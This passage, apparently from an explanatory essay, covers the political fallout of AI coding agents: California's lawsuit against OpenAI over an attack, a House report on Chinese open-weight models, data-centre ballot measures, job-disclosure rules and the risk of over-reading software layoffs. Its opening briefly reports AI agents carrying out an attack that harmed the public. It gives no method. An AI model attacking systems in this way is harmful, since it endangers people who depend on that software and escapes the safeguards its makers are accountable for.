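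On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). The claim that progress in coding led to this lawsuit is an inference. The agents needed considerable skill with software to carry out the attack, but the state's complaint is about OpenAI's precautions, and better safeguards might have stopped equally skilled agents.

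Governments can act on an incident like this more easily than on a higher benchmark score, because the incident has a date, a victim and a company to hold responsible. It also concerns far more people than programmers' jobs do, since nearly everyone depends on software that could be attacked.

Coding tools have also come up in Congress. In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies, including the maker of the coding tool Cursor, that use Chinese AI models with downloadable weights, which any company can run and adapt. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) reports that the chairs called the trend a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Their other examples included Airbnb and DoorDash, so they were worried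 about Chinese models in general, not only their use in coding.

### What voters respond to

Voters have given their clearest verdict on data centres. On 3 November, they sided against them in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten US states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Coding agents need computing power, so their popularity probably adds to the demand for data centres, though this is an inference. A resident can vote against a data centre because of the electricity bill without having any opinion about what its computers do.

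Concern about jobs has also influenced the law, through New York's question about automation. Narayanan and Kapoor report that stronger state and federal disclosure rules are being developed. These rules cover every occupation, although many of the best-known layoffs happened at software companies.

National polls don't show how much the example of software shapes people's views of AI. When Pew found that half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI, it had asked about AI in daily life, and respondents could have been thinking of chatbots, their jobs or a nearby data centre. A pollster could find out by asking people which uses of AI they had in mind, or by showing a random half of them a story about coding agents before asking everyone the same questions.

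### Two opposite errors

Fewer than 4% of US workers are coders, but gains in coding also affect other jobs and industries. Lawyers and analysts use code that agents write for them, and agents can find flaws in the software that hospitals and banks run. A health department that ignored coding agents because it employs few programmers could leave its hospitals open to attacks that had become much easier to carry out.

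The opposite error is to treat software as proof that all office work is next. Dario Amodei has predicted that AI could push unemployment to 20%, according to SIEPR. The layoffs at Block, Snap and Intuit are poor evidence for that, because each company had other reasons to cut costs. The number of coders in the United States was also still growing after three years of AI tools. Some occupations could fare better than software because their results are harder to check, and others could fare worse because customers won't buy more of what they produce. A college that closed its accounting course because of Dorsey's letter would be relying on one payments company's explanation of its own layoffs. It would learn more by asking local accounting firms how many beginners they hired this year and which tasks they now give to AI.
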